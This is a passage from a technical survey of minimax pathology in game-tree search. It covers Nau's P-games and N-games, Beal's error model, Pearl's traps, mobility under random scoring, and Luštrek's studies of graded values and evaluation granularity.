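| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the first player keeps the left half, the second player keeps its top two rows. Each column of the remaining block contains a 1, so the second player wins whichever column the first player keeps. In the right half, the top and bottom blocks each have a column with no 1s, so the first player can win by keeping that column. Keeping the right half is therefore the only winning move.

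Nau's evaluation function, the obvious one for this game, counts the squares on which a player wins, and its 1983 form divides this count by the number of squares left. The first player wins on six of the eight squares in the left half but only four of the eight in the right half. A program that searches one move deep therefore keeps the left half and loses against perfect play.

At depth 2, the search includes the second player's reply. The best reply to either move leaves a block with two 1s and two 0s, so the moves tie and the program picks one at random.

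At depth 3, it finds that it can reach a column of two 0s in the right half but not in the left, and it makes the winning choice. In general, a search that stops one move before the end of a P-game plays perfectly. With one move left, the last player can win if any remaining square contains a 1 and loses otherwise, and the evaluation function always tells these two cases apart.

### Why the squares are filled at the balance point

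The share of 1s on the board determines whether both players have a real chance of winning. If a share x of the squares contains 1s, the last player has a forced win in a game of k moves with probability s_k(b, x), which follows the same recursion as in the 1983 theorem. At any share other than the balance point, nearly every large board is a win for the same player.

Nau therefore gave each square a 1 with probability w_b. With two moves per position, the last player then has a forced win on 38% of boards if the game lasts an even number of moves and 62% if it lasts an odd number, regardless of board size. Beal's model has the same balance of wins and losses, because a 1 marks a lost position for the player who would move next.

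### Searching deeper in P-games

Nau calculated decision accuracy exactly for games with two moves per position and up to 15 moves left. The program had to choose between one winning and one losing move, so a random choice would be correct 50% of the time.

| Search depth | 7 moves left | 11 moves left | 15 moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 65.2% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 63.8% | 57.4% |
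| 5 | 80.6% | 62.9% | 56.3% |
| 7 | 100% | 61.9% | 55.5% |
| 9 | – | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| 11 | – | 100% | 54.0% |
| 13 | – | – | 50.1% |
| 14 | – | – | 100% |

Deeper search helps with seven moves left, but with 11 or 15 left, accuracy declines as the search deepens, then jumps to 100% when the search comes within one move of the end. A simulation with 3,200 random games for each number of moves left, from 3 to 14, agreed with the exact results to within about 4%.

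Deeper searches choose worse even though they evaluate positions closer to the end of the game, where the evaluation function is much more accurate. When the program compares two positions directly, it chooses correctly 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left and 94.7% with three left.

The scores do not improve quickly enough. In Beal's model with two moves per position, small errors have to fall by 35% for every two extra moves of search to keep accuracy steady. In the P-game, the error of a direct comparison is 41.2% with 15 moves left and 38.4% with 13 left, a reduction of only 7%. Between seven and five moves left, it falls from 23.5% to 15.1%, a reduction of 36%, and this is roughly where deeper search begins to help. The agreement is only approximate, since the 35% figure applies to small errors and to functions that return only "won" or "lost".

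The 1983 recursion explains why accuracy is almost exactly 50% at depth 13 with 15 moves left. The search stops at blocks of four squares and scores each block by its number of 1s. About 49% of these blocks contain at least two 1s, and 16% contain at least three. As the scores are backed up, the share of positions with a value of at least 2 rises towards 100% because 49% is above the balance point, while the share with a value of at least 3 falls towards zero because 16% is below it. After twelve levels, more than 99.8% of positions have a value of exactly 2, so the program can hardly tell any of them apart.

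Accuracy rises slightly from depth 11 to depth 12, to 55.5%, interrupting the decline. At depth 12, the search stops at blocks of eight squares, whose shares lie closer to the dividing line, so the values merge more slowly.

### More moves per position

The 1983 theorem suggests that a game that is not pathological with few moves per position might become pathological with many. Nau tested this on P-games with five, six and seven moves left, which show no overall decline when each position has two moves. The tests covered two to six moves per position, but only up to five for games with seven moves left, because six took too long to compute.

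Nau simulated 3,200 games for each setting. He discarded boards where the available moves all won or all lost, and measured decision accuracy on the rest by comparing one winning move with one losing move.

With seven moves left and five moves per position, accuracy fell from 59.4% at depth 1 to 53.8% at depth 5, then rose to 100% at depth 6. Each figure comes from 3,200 games and has a standard error of at most 0.9 percentage points, so chance can explain some of the small differences between neighbouring depths but not the overall fall.

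Here too, the deeper search used better scores. A depth-3 search with seven moves left evaluates positions with four moves left. Comparing two such positions directly gives the right answer 69.2% of the time, but the search chose correctly only 55.9% of the time.

The evaluation function alone cannot cause the decline. On P-games with two moves per position, Nau found none when the program treated the same scores as probabilities and multiplied them instead of minimaxing.

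Nau pointed out in the thesis that a player who searches less deeply would have the advantage for most of a pathological game. Near the end, however, the deeper-searching opponent would start playing perfectly several moves before the other player, and might then recover and win.

### The same game with a different board

P-games meet only one of the theorem's two main conditions. Their squares are independent, so the scores of different positions at the same level are also independent. P-games fail the other condition because a lost position never receives the top score, which requires every square to win for the same player. Nau concluded that the effect extends beyond the games covered by the theorem.

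He had already devised a second game in 1982, later called the *N-game*, to test the role of independence. It has the same moves, winning rule and evaluation function as the P-game, but the board is filled differently. Each branch of the game tree receives a value of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each final square corresponds to one path through the tree, and it contains a 1 if the values along that path sum to more than zero. Two squares separated only by the last move share every value but one, so they usually have the same result.

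In a game of four moves, suppose the first two branches are both +1. Their sum is 2, so each square in that part of the board contains a 1 unless both remaining branches are −1, which gives it a 75% chance of a 1. If the first two branches are both −1, the final sum is at most zero, and no square in that part contains a 1. The board therefore has strong and weak regions, whereas in a P-game every square has the same chance of a 1 regardless of its neighbours.

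The table compares the two games with seven moves left.

| Search depth | P-game, 2 moves per position | P-game, 5 moves per position | N-game, 2 moves per position | N-game, 5 moves per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
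| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the N-game with five moves per position, deeper search reduced wrong choices from about 99 in 3,200 at depth 1 to about six at depth 5. None of the N-games Nau tested was pathological. In longer games with two moves per position, accuracy with 13 moves left rose from about 91% at depth 1 to 98.6% at depth 11 in the N-game, but fell from 61.6% to 52.1% over the same depths in the P-game.

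P-games and N-games differ in more than the independence of their squares. Counting winning squares is also much more accurate in N-games. With five moves per position, it gives the right answer at depth 1 96.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% in P-games. This higher accuracy cannot fully explain why deeper search affects the two games differently, however, because even very small errors grow with depth in Beal's model.

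Nau thought the contrast supported the idea that chess and checkers avoid pathology because positions reached from the same parent tend to be similar in strength. Two artificial games are limited evidence for such a general claim, but they do show that the arrangement of wins and losses on the board can determine whether deeper search helps, even when the rules and evaluation function are the same.

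## Which features of real games protect them?

In the 1980s several researchers proposed five features that might protect real games from pathology, as the arrangement of the board protects N-games. These were several winning moves in a won position, neighbouring positions of similar strength, early endings, varying numbers of moves, and positions reachable by more than one route.

### More than one winning move

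In Beal's model, one level of search multiplies small errors by b in lost positions and by P₁ in won ones, where P₁ is the share of won positions with exactly one winning move. Two levels therefore multiply them by b × P₁, and errors shrink with depth if

$$b\,P_1<1$$

and grow if the product is greater than 1. Schrüfer, who co-wrote a competition chess program, published this condition in 1986. Beal's balanced tree with two moves per position fails it, because P₁ is 76% and the product is 1.53. A game with 30 moves per position meets it only if fewer than one won position in 30 depends on a single move.

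Schrüfer also considered trees in which every won position has the same number of winning moves, m. If m is at least 2, P₁ is zero, and errors die out as long as they start small enough. The program misreads a won position only if it misreads all m winning moves, which happens with probability of at most p^m. The next level multiplies this by b at most, so the error shrinks if b·p^m is less than p. The limits for the two kinds of leaf error are

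$$p<\left(\frac1b\right)^{\frac{1}{m-1}},\qquad q<\left(\frac1b\right)^{\frac{m}{m-1}},$$

where p is again the probability of reading a lost position as won, and q the probability of reading a won position as lost. With 30 moves, three of them winning, p may be as high as 18%, but q must stay below 0.6%. Kaindl objected that nothing in the experience of chess programmers suggested that one of the two errors was so rare. The condition does fit Nau's finding that deeper search can help on G(3, 1), where a won position has three winning moves and one losing move.

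Ingo Althöfer confirmed Schrüfer's results in 1989 and added a stronger one for symmetric errors. According to Luštrek, Althöfer proved that if minimaxing is pathological on a tree of this kind, so is every other rule that calculates a position's value from the values of its successors.

### Neighbouring positions of similar strength

A chess move changes only a small part of the board, so a player who is far ahead usually stays ahead after most moves. Beal, Nau, and Bratko and Gams all concluded in 1982 that this similarity between successive positions might protect real games from pathology, but they modelled it differently.

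Beal added a *clustering factor* to his model, the share of positions whose moves all lead to the same value. He found that errors still grow when the factor is small but shrink when it is large. A simple version with two moves per position shows why. Suppose that in a share f of positions both moves lead to the same value, and that in the rest the two values are independent. If k is the share of lost positions, it stays the same from level to level when

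$$k=f(1-k)+(1-f)(1-k)^2 .$$

The share of won positions with exactly one winning move is then

$$P_1=2(1-f)\,k .$$

With f = 0, these formulas give the 38.2% and 76% of Beal's original tree. As f rises, P₁ falls, because a pair of lost positions gives the player above them two winning moves instead of one. P₁ reaches one half, the limit in Schrüfer's condition, when f is 5/12 (about 42%), and at higher values of f small errors shrink with depth.

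The table compares independent moves with a tree in which f is 60%. The evaluation function misclassifies 10% of leaves in both cases, and its errors are independent even within a cluster.

| Levels searched below the position | Overall error, independent moves | Decision accuracy, independent moves | Overall error, f = 60% | Decision accuracy, f = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
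| 2 | 14.1% | 86.0% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 81.0% | 6.8% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 39.3% | 63.4% | 3.6% | 96.6% |

The improvement takes two levels to appear. After one level, the error in the clustered tree rises slightly, to 10.7%, because lost positions are still more common than positions with two winning moves.

Larger branching factors need less of this clustering. With 40 moves per position, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 14%. A position is lost when all 40 moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so these clusters raise the overall share of lost positions from 6.6% to nearly 13%. As a result, a won position rarely has only one winning move. But a cluster of 40 identical values is a much stronger assumption than a cluster of two.

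Bratko and Gams assumed that some whole subtrees belong to one player, who wins however the game continues from there. Inside such a subtree, the program misreads a position where the winner moves only if it misreads every move, while one mistake is enough where the loser moves. If e is the error rate at the leaves, the rate two levels higher is

$$1-(1-e^b)^b \quad\text{or}\quad \big(1-(1-e)^b\big)^b,$$

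depending on whether the winner or the loser makes the last move before the leaves. For b = 2, an error of 10% falls to 2.0% in the first case and 3.6% in the second. After four levels it is below 0.1% and about 0.5%. The search therefore reads the top of such a subtree almost without error, and these reliable values steady the rest of the tree.

Nau's N-game uses a third kind of similarity, in which a position's strength changes gradually from move to move. Pearl doubted that real games are so steady. He argued that neighbouring chess positions seem similar partly because people consider only reasonable moves, and that it is hard to imagine a position too strong for a really stupid move to spoil. Kaindl replied that a chess program searches every move, including the stupid ones. Most positions at the end of its search are therefore so lopsided that one more bad move would not change the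 winner.

Kaindl's reply is persuasive for the positions that a program actually searches, but it is based on experience with chess programs rather than a count. Beal counted positions in a complete database of the king-and-pawn-against-king endgame and found enough clustering to make minimaxing beneficial, though this endgame is far simpler than most of chess. Kaindl also thought that similar true values could not be the whole explanation, because deeper search improved play only modestly in N-games but dramatically in chess.

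In a simulation, Luštrek and Gams generated many random trees and found that the one-player subtrees of Bratko and Gams did not remove the pathology. The pathology did disappear when a low share of won positions had only one winning move, but the share had to be lower than Schrüfer had calculated. Luštrek could not explain the discrepancies and did not rule out a mistake in the program that generated the trees.

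Researchers who study the speed of search algorithms have also criticized the assumption of independent values. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025), in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, point out that in the standard model, with independent leaves and a finite set of values, the value at the top of a deep tree is almost always the same. They consider this an artifact of the model's design.

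### Games that end early

In 1983 Pearl proposed that chess and similar games avoid pathology because they can end at almost any point. He called a sudden loss a *trap*. When a search reaches a trap, the program uses the exact result instead of an estimate. Deeper searches find more traps, so they combine the estimates with a larger number of exact values.

The number of traps needed follows from a small change to Beal's model. Suppose that in a share t of positions, the player to move has already lost and the game is over. The share of lost positions then stays constant when

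$$k=t+(1-t)(1-k)^b .$$

When errors are rare, misreading one move changes the reading of the position above it only if the other b − 1 moves all lead to positions that the opponent wins. Only a share 1 − t of positions have any moves to misread, so each level of search multiplies small errors by

$$g=(1-t)\,b\,(1-k)^{b-1}.$$

With t = 0 and b = 2, this is Beal's growth factor of 1.24. Setting g to 1 and solving the two equations together gives Pearl's threshold:

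$$t=1-\frac{(b+1)^{\,1-1/b}}{b}.$$

Traps must make up about 13% of positions for b = 2, 16% for b = 5 and 8% for b = 30.

Traps also help when most positions have the same value. Without traps, a program misjudges most of the rare positions with the other value. In Pearl's model with traps, those rare positions get their value from a trap somewhere below them. The program evaluates the trap correctly, so it usually evaluates the rare position correctly too.

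Chess has far too few early endings to reach the threshold. Kaindl reported that checkmates and stalemates usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions in the chess program Merlin's search trees at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, and seldom as much as 1%. He added that searching deeper is very useful in chess even when the search doesn't reach any finished games. He suspected that traps look so powerful in Pearl's analysis because all the other values in the model are independent.

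Bruce Abramson widened the idea to include any position that the program recognizes as a certain win or loss, even if the game hasn't ended. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), written in the mid-1980s and put online much later, describes a test on Pearl's board-splitting game. The player who cuts horizontally moves last there, and wins if the final square is a 1. A full row of 1s guarantees that player a win, since every vertical cut leaves part of the row on the board. A full column of 0s likewise guarantees a win for the player who cuts vertically.

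Abramson compared the usual count of 1s with a second function that also checks for full rows and columns, and for a main diagonal of 1s. If it finds any of these, it returns the best or worst possible score. For each board size, Abramson generated 100 random games. Both players used the same function, but one looked only at the next moves and the other searched deeper. Wherever counting alone was pathological, the second function was not. It also helped on a smaller board where counting was not pathological. On a board that takes 12 moves to play, the deeper-searching player won 66 of 100 games with counting alone and 90 with the second function.

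With only 100 games per setting, small changes between depths mean little, and the diagonal check favours one of the players. The overall contrast is still striking, because only the program's ability to recognize some results early had changed. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, adds that the second function recognized fewer certain results than Pearl's threshold requires. Abramson explained that the function finds more of them on the smaller boards deep in the tree, whereas Pearl had spread the traps evenly. Traps also prevented pathology in the simulation by Luštrek and Gams, but more were needed than Pearl had calculated.

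### Uneven numbers of moves

Most of the models give every position the same number of moves. In a 1983 doctoral thesis, Gérard Michon let the number vary and found that pathology is inevitable if it is constant but not if it varies. The example that Luštrek describes is a geometric distribution, in which a position has x moves with probability

$$P(x)=a(1-a)^x,\qquad x=0,1,2,\dots$$

If a player with no moves loses, the calculation used for traps shows that each level of search multiplies small errors by 1 − k, the share of won positions. This share is always less than 1, so small errors shrink whatever the average number of moves.

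Suppose positions have 30 moves on average. One sixth of positions are then lost, and each level multiplies small errors by 5/6. The errors shrink because lost positions have only about four moves on average, since a position with many moves probably has a winning one. Each lost position therefore offers about four chances to mistake a losing move for a winning one, not 30. Won positions tend to have many moves, often including more than one that wins.

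Part of this protection comes from early endings, since about 3% of positions in the example have no moves. That is less than half the 8% that Pearl's formula requires when every position has 30 moves. If the distribution starts at one move instead of zero, so that the game never ends early, the growth factor is exactly 1. Uneven branching of this kind then stops small errors from growing, but some early endings are needed to make them shrink.

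The geometric distribution describes chess poorly because it makes zero the most common number of moves in a position, even when the average is 30. Luštrek considered Michon's work too theoretical to compare easily with the rest. Lost positions plausibly tend to have fewer moves in many real games, but the size of this difference would have to be measured for each game.

Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko found in chess endgames and artificial trees that evaluation errors can grow with depth when one player consistently has many more moves than the other. Taking the maximum over that player's many moves favors overestimates, and taking the minimum over the opponent's fewer moves only partly corrects them. As in the rook endgame, the resulting shift in values hardly affects the choice of move.

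### Searching with random scores

A program can also use the number of available moves to tell which positions are good. In 1994 Don Beal and Martin Smith had a chess program score the positions at the end of its search with random numbers, and found that it played better the deeper it searched. The program did recognize finished games, so to avoid favouring the deeper search, they let the shallower program recognize them just as far ahead.

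A random number says nothing about a position, so the improvement must have come from the tree. If the program looks only one move ahead, every move has the same chance of the highest score, and it plays at random. If it looks two moves ahead, the opponent's best reply is the lowest of several random numbers. The lowest of many numbers tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, so the program tends to prefer moves that leave the opponent few replies. When ties are negligible, it prefers a move that allows r₁ replies to one that allows r₂ with probability

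$$\frac{r_2}{r_1+r_2}.$$

It therefore chooses a move that allows two replies over one that allows three 60% of the time.

Searching a third level brings in the program's own next moves. Suppose the program has three continuations after each of the two replies to the first move, but only two after each of the three replies to the second. The value of each reply is now the highest of two or three random numbers, which favours the move with more continuations. The program chooses the first move about 75% of the time. The deeper search has strengthened its preference for *mobility*, the freedom to choose among many moves while the opponent has few.

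Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this result in 2001, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. They assumed that after any given move, all positions at the same level have the same number of moves. One move *dominates* another if, at every later level, it gives the opponent no more moves and the player no fewer. They showed that a search with random scores is at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other, and more likely if the numbers of moves differ at any level.

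Choosing mobile positions improves play only if mobility correlates with winning. Levene and Fenner cite an analysis of grandmaster games by Dap Hartmann that found a strong correlation between the two in chess, and note that restricting the opponent's moves is a well-known strategy in Othello. Even then, deeper search does not always help. Levene and Fenner guarantee an improvement only when the search is at least two moves deeper, the range of random scores is large, and good moves lead to much greater mobility than bad ones.

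These results show a limitation of the uniform trees in which Nau and Beal found pathology. If every position has the same number of moves, a search with random scores is equally likely to choose any move, at any depth. Only the scores at the leaves of such a tree contain information about who is winning. In chess, the shape of the tree also contains some, and a deeper search collects more of it.

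The experiment shows that real trees provide a gain that might offset any damage minimaxing does to a good evaluation function's estimates. It does not show that errors in such a function stop growing. A random function has no accuracy to lose, so its play can improve even if minimaxing would make better estimates worse. The gain may be smaller for a function that already measures mobility, as Shannon's did.

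### Several routes to the same position

In chess, different orders of moves often lead to the same position. In *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology*, Nau (1983) designed a game, the *G-game*, to test whether this affects pathology. It is played on a row of numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The players take turns removing a number from either end until one is left. The player who moved last wins if it is +1 and loses if it is −1.

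Removing a number from the left and then one from the right leaves the same row as removing them in the opposite order, so after d moves there are only d + 1 different positions. A P-game with two moves per position has 2^d. Nau proved that the backed-up value always depends on just two or three of the d + 1 positions, which lie near the middle of the row. Either player can keep play near the middle by answering a removal at one end with a removal at the other.

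In a P-game, each extra level of search adds more positions whose errors might combine, whereas in a G-game only two or three positions matter, however deep the search goes. The quality of the choice in a G-game therefore depends only on how accurately the evaluation function scores those positions. Deeper search helps if the function is more accurate deeper in the game and does harm if it is less accurate.

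Nau tested two evaluation functions on every possible G-game position with 3 to 13 moves left. One calculates the share of numbers in the row that favour a player, and the other gives more weight to numbers near the middle. The table shows decision accuracy with 13 moves left.

| Search depth | Simple share | Weighted towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
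| 7 | 50.0% | 90.6% |
| 9 | 53.1% | 96.9% |
| 11 | 75.0% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

The simple function is useless until the search gets close to the end of the game, but searching deeper with it never makes decisions worse. With the weighted function, accuracy fell slightly between depths 1 and 2 for some shorter games. With nine moves left, for example, it fell from 90.2% to 88.3%. Nau found no lasting decline for either function.

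G-games are an extreme case, because almost every line of play leads to the same few positions. Different lines of play often reach the same position in chess too, but most chess moves also lead to positions that the alternatives cannot reach. The experiment shows that this overlap can remove pathology, but it doesn't measure how much of chess's protection comes from it.

### One cause or several?

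Nau presented shared routes as another reason neighbouring positions are similar. If two moves lead to positions with some of the same successors, those positions will often have the same value. With two moves left in a G-game, the two positions a player can choose between have the same winner 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% if their values were independent. Luštrek extended the argument to early endings, or traps. A finished game is like the top of a subtree in which every continuation has the same result, so Luštrek classed traps as an extreme form of the one-player subtrees that Bratko and Gams had described.

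Nau thought in 1983 that several factors might each be enough to prevent pathology, and that his results did not conflict with Pearl's. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question which combinations of factors matter most.

Similarity between positions only partly explains why a game is protected when different sequences of moves lead to the same position. The search also has fewer separate estimates, so the errors along different routes are no longer independent, as in Bachet's game.

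The case for early endings is weaker if similarity means that positions reached from the same parent have similar values. In Pearl's model, the values of neighbouring positions remain independent even when one of them is a trap. In Michon's trees, neither early endings nor varying numbers of moves make neighbouring positions alike. Both features work by reducing the number of single mistakes that can change the reading of a position, as similarity does in Beal's clustered tree.

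Abramson's experiment is the clearest evidence that neighbouring positions don't need to be similar for a game to avoid pathology. It used randomly filled boards, as in Nau's P-games, so neighbouring positions were no more alike than in those games. A better evaluation function was enough to remove the pathology in the cases tested.

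## Does the result depend on how positions are scored?

Abramson removed pathology by having the evaluation function recognize more positions. Other researchers questioned how the models describe the function's errors. In Beal's model, the function confuses wins with losses equally often at every depth. Real programs return graded scores, and an error in a graded score changes the apparent winner only if the position is close.

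### Graded values and fixed noise

In *Is real-valued minimax pathological?*, Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2006) used real numbers for both the true values of positions and the program's estimates. Luštrek's thesis describes the version with independent values, in which every position has b moves and a true value between 0 and 1. The leaves of a tree ten moves deep get random values drawn uniformly from that range, and minimaxing determines the true values above them. To imitate a search of depth d, the simulation adds normally distributed noise to the true values at that depth and backs up the results. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at every depth.

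To allow a comparison with Beal's model, Luštrek treated values below the balance point (0.382 for a branching factor of 2) as losses for Max and values above it as wins.

Luštrek generated 10,000 trees with two moves per position and added ten sets of noise to each. As the search deepened, the backed-up value at the root came closer to the true value, and the program chose the wrong move less often. It also confused wins with losses less often, though this rate swung between odd and even depths. Trees with five moves per position and less noise gave similar results. Pathology appeared only when the noise reached about 0.3, almost a third of the range. Luštrek discounted this case because a function that noisy confuses wins with losses nearly 45% of the time, which is close to guessing.

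### Why the same noise does less harm further down

Repeated minimums and maximums discard extreme values, so the true values crowd together towards the top of the tree. Let F_i(x) be the share of positions on level i with a true value below x, counting levels down from the root. Where Max moves, the value is below x only if both moves lead to values below x. Where Min moves, one such move is enough. Two levels higher, the share is therefore

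$$F_{i-2}(x)=\Big[1-\big(1-F_i(x)\big)^2\Big]^2 = 4F_i(x)^2-4F_i(x)^3+F_i(x)^4 .$$

At the leaves, F(x) = x, and 20% of positions lie within 0.1 of the dividing line. Two levels up, F(x) = 4x² − 4x³ + x⁴, and the share rises to F(0.482) − F(0.282), or about 30%. At the root, it is 95%.

To make the consequences easy to calculate, suppose the evaluation function is always wrong by exactly 0.1, too high or too low with equal probability. It misjudges the winner in half of the positions within 0.1 of the line between wins and losses. The table compares this fixed noise with Beal's assumption of a fixed rate of win-loss errors, here 10%, where the function mistakes as many wins for losses as losses for wins.

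| Search depth | Win-loss error at that depth, fixed noise | Win-loss error at the root after the search, fixed noise | Win-loss error at the root after the search, fixed 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 41.0% | 44.6% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 41.0% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 22.2% | 38.1% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 36.1% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

The two assumptions give the same result at depth 10, where the leaves are equally reliable in both cases, but different results for shallower searches. With fixed noise, evaluating the root directly is little better than guessing who is winning, so a ten-move search improves on it. With a fixed win-loss error, the direct evaluation is already correct 90% of the time, and searching makes the result less accurate.

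Fixed noise produces exactly the improvement with depth that Pearl had found necessary and thought unrealistic. At the dividing line, the slope of the two-level formula is

$$8x-12x^2+4x^3\approx 1.528\quad\text{at } x=0.382,$$

which is also the factor by which small errors grow over two levels in Beal's model. Positions near the line are 1.528 times as dense two levels higher, so small noise changes the apparent winner 1.528 times as often there. The two factors agree for every branching factor, because the same formula governs how true values crowd together and how errors spread.

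When the noise is very small, the two effects therefore cancel, and searching deeper barely changes the win-loss error. Larger noise makes both effects weaker than this factor suggests, but it weakens the growth of errors more. A factor of 1.528 would turn a 10% error at the leaves into 83% at the root after ten levels, compared with 34.7% in the table. Luštrek showed that deeper search helps when b = 2, using an approximation that fails when the noise is large. In the simulations, deeper search also helped less at a noise level of about 0.016 than at 0.1.

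### Which kind of error stays the same?

Luštrek brought pathology back by adjusting the noise so that the evaluation function confused wins with losses 10% of the time at every depth. Deeper searches then confused wins with losses more often and were more likely to choose the wrong move. Keeping the function's error at 10% required noise about eight times as large ten moves ahead as at the root.

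Luštrek thought it unlikely that a program's scores become less accurate with depth in this way. Fixed noise seems a more natural assumption for a function that returns graded scores, but it requires the true values to be graded too, whereas a chess position under perfect play is only won, drawn or lost.

Luštrek replied that these labels are not enough to play well. A program that used only these labels would keep choosing won positions, but it might not reach checkmate before the fifty-move rule ended the game. Some lost positions also offer better chances than others against an opponent who makes mistakes. Luštrek therefore defined true values as those that lead to the best possible play. In a won endgame, for example, the true value could be the number of moves to checkmate.

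This is a reasonable account of the information a program needs, but it doesn't show that real evaluation functions have the same noise at every depth on such a scale. In P-games, deeper search still led to worse choices even though Nau's function returns many different scores, so graded scores don't always prevent pathology.

Luštrek compared the chess program Crafty with a related model in which values change gradually from one position to the next, as in Nau's N-games. For 450,000 positions that Crafty visited during a game, Luštrek measured how much its evaluation changed after each possible move. Most changes were small, and they roughly followed a normal distribution, as in the model. The model was pathological only when its range of values was too narrow for positions' values to differ from their parents' values as they normally would.

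The comparison supports the idea that nearby chess positions have similar scores. However, it used Crafty's own evaluations, so it provides no evidence about how the errors in those evaluations change with depth. Measuring the errors would require the positions' true values, which are available for some endgames but not for most of chess.

### When the higher of two noisy scores is more accurate

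Fixed noise explains why a shallow search may start with a high win-loss error, but it does not by itself explain why backed-up scores come closer to the true values. Taking the maximum of several noisy scores favours overestimates, which seems likely to make the backed-up scores less accurate.

Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* explains the improvement with two moves available to Max. The better move has true value μ_H and noisy score H, and the worse one has true value μ_L and noisy score L. The position's true value is μ_H, but the program gives it the higher of H and L.

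If H is below μ_H, L may be higher than H and bring the result closer to μ_H. If H is above μ_H, L changes the result only when it is higher than H, which increases the error. Because L is centred on a lower value, it corrects an underestimate more often than it worsens an overestimate.

The probability density of the backed-up score combines the two ways in which a score x can be the maximum:

$$f_{\max}(x)=f_L(x)\,P(H<x)+f_H(x)\,P(L<x).$$

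The following figures come from applying this formula to normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. They give the root-mean-square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

| Difference between the true values | Error of each score | Error of the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

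The benefit is largest when the moves differ by about as much as the noise. If they are equally good, the maximum is no more accurate than either score. If they are far apart, the worse move almost never has the higher score, so its score can't correct errors in the better move's score. For the same reason, deeper search helps little when the noise is very small.

In Beal's model, this correction is impossible in a lost position. Both moves have the lowest possible value, so errors in scoring them can only make the position look better.

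Luštrek's 2004 paper repeats the calculation over ten levels, assuming that each pair of moves differs by 1 and the leaf noise is also 1. The scores become less scattered at each level, and the program becomes less likely to prefer the worse move. The probability of this error falls from 24% with direct evaluation to about 21% after one level of search. The maximum still tends to be too high, but this raises both moves' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

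The argument is limited because it assumes a constant difference, and Luštrek acknowledged that the explanation was less general than one might wish. When the leaves are independent, the differences between moves shrink towards the root, so the size of the benefit changes from level to level.

### How many different scores are enough?

The evaluation function in a real program can return only a limited number of different values. To study the effect of this number, called *granularity*, Luštrek divided the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and gave all positions in the same interval the same value. The threshold between wins and losses always fell on a boundary between intervals. With two intervals, the model is equivalent to Beal's.

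For each number of values, Luštrek chose a noise level that gave a 10% win-loss error when the program evaluated the root directly, and used that level at every depth. With two moves per position and a tree ten moves deep, searching deeper increased the win-loss error when there were few values. The increase shrank as the number of values rose and disappeared between 20 and 25 values.

Coarse scores restore pathology because minimaxing makes extreme values rare near the root. In a tree with four values, fewer than 5% of positions five levels below the root have one of the two outer values, and the share is even smaller higher up. Nearly all positions at these levels therefore have one of the two values next to the line between wins and losses, so the same noise confuses wins with losses about equally often at each level, as Beal had assumed.

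A higher branching factor removes extreme values more quickly, because each position passes only one of its b values up the tree. In *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007), Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues measured how many values were needed to avoid pathology in trees with independent leaves. They simulated 10,000 trees for each setting and compared how often the program chose a wrong move at depths 1 and 5.

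| Moves per position | Values at which pathology disappeared |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 39 |
| 8 | 58 |
| 9 | 85 |

The threshold for two moves per position is lower than in Luštrek's thesis, but the two studies used different depths and different measures of error. The exact numbers also matter less at high branching factors. With nine moves per position, the error rates at the two depths stayed within 2% of each other from 46 to 152 values.

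Similarity between neighbouring positions generally reduced the number of values needed to avoid pathology, but its effect depended on how Kaluža and colleagues built the trees. In one version, each position's value was close to its parent's, and pathology persisted with few values even when this similarity was strongest, which surprised the researchers. In another, they sorted the leaf values, and pathology disappeared for small branching factors but not for larger ones.

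Deeper search can also help in one part of a tree and hurt in another. Luštrek simulated a tree 16 moves deep with two moves per position and 52 possible values. For a search from the root, the win-loss error rose up to depth 4 and then fell, but it did not drop below the error of a direct evaluation until depth 15. The effect was small, since the error stayed between about 14% and 16% at all depths. When the search began at least four moves into the game, where the true values were not crowded together, every extra level of search reduced the error.

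Nau's 1983 theorem does not apply if scores are spread evenly over a continuous range, because the chance of getting exactly the highest score is then zero.

### Why earlier studies disagreed about extra values

In 1982, Bratko and Gams had already replaced the wins and losses in Beal's model with more than two equally common true values, and used as many estimated values as true ones. They found the same pathology. Pearl kept two true values but allowed many estimated ones, even real numbers, and also found no important difference.

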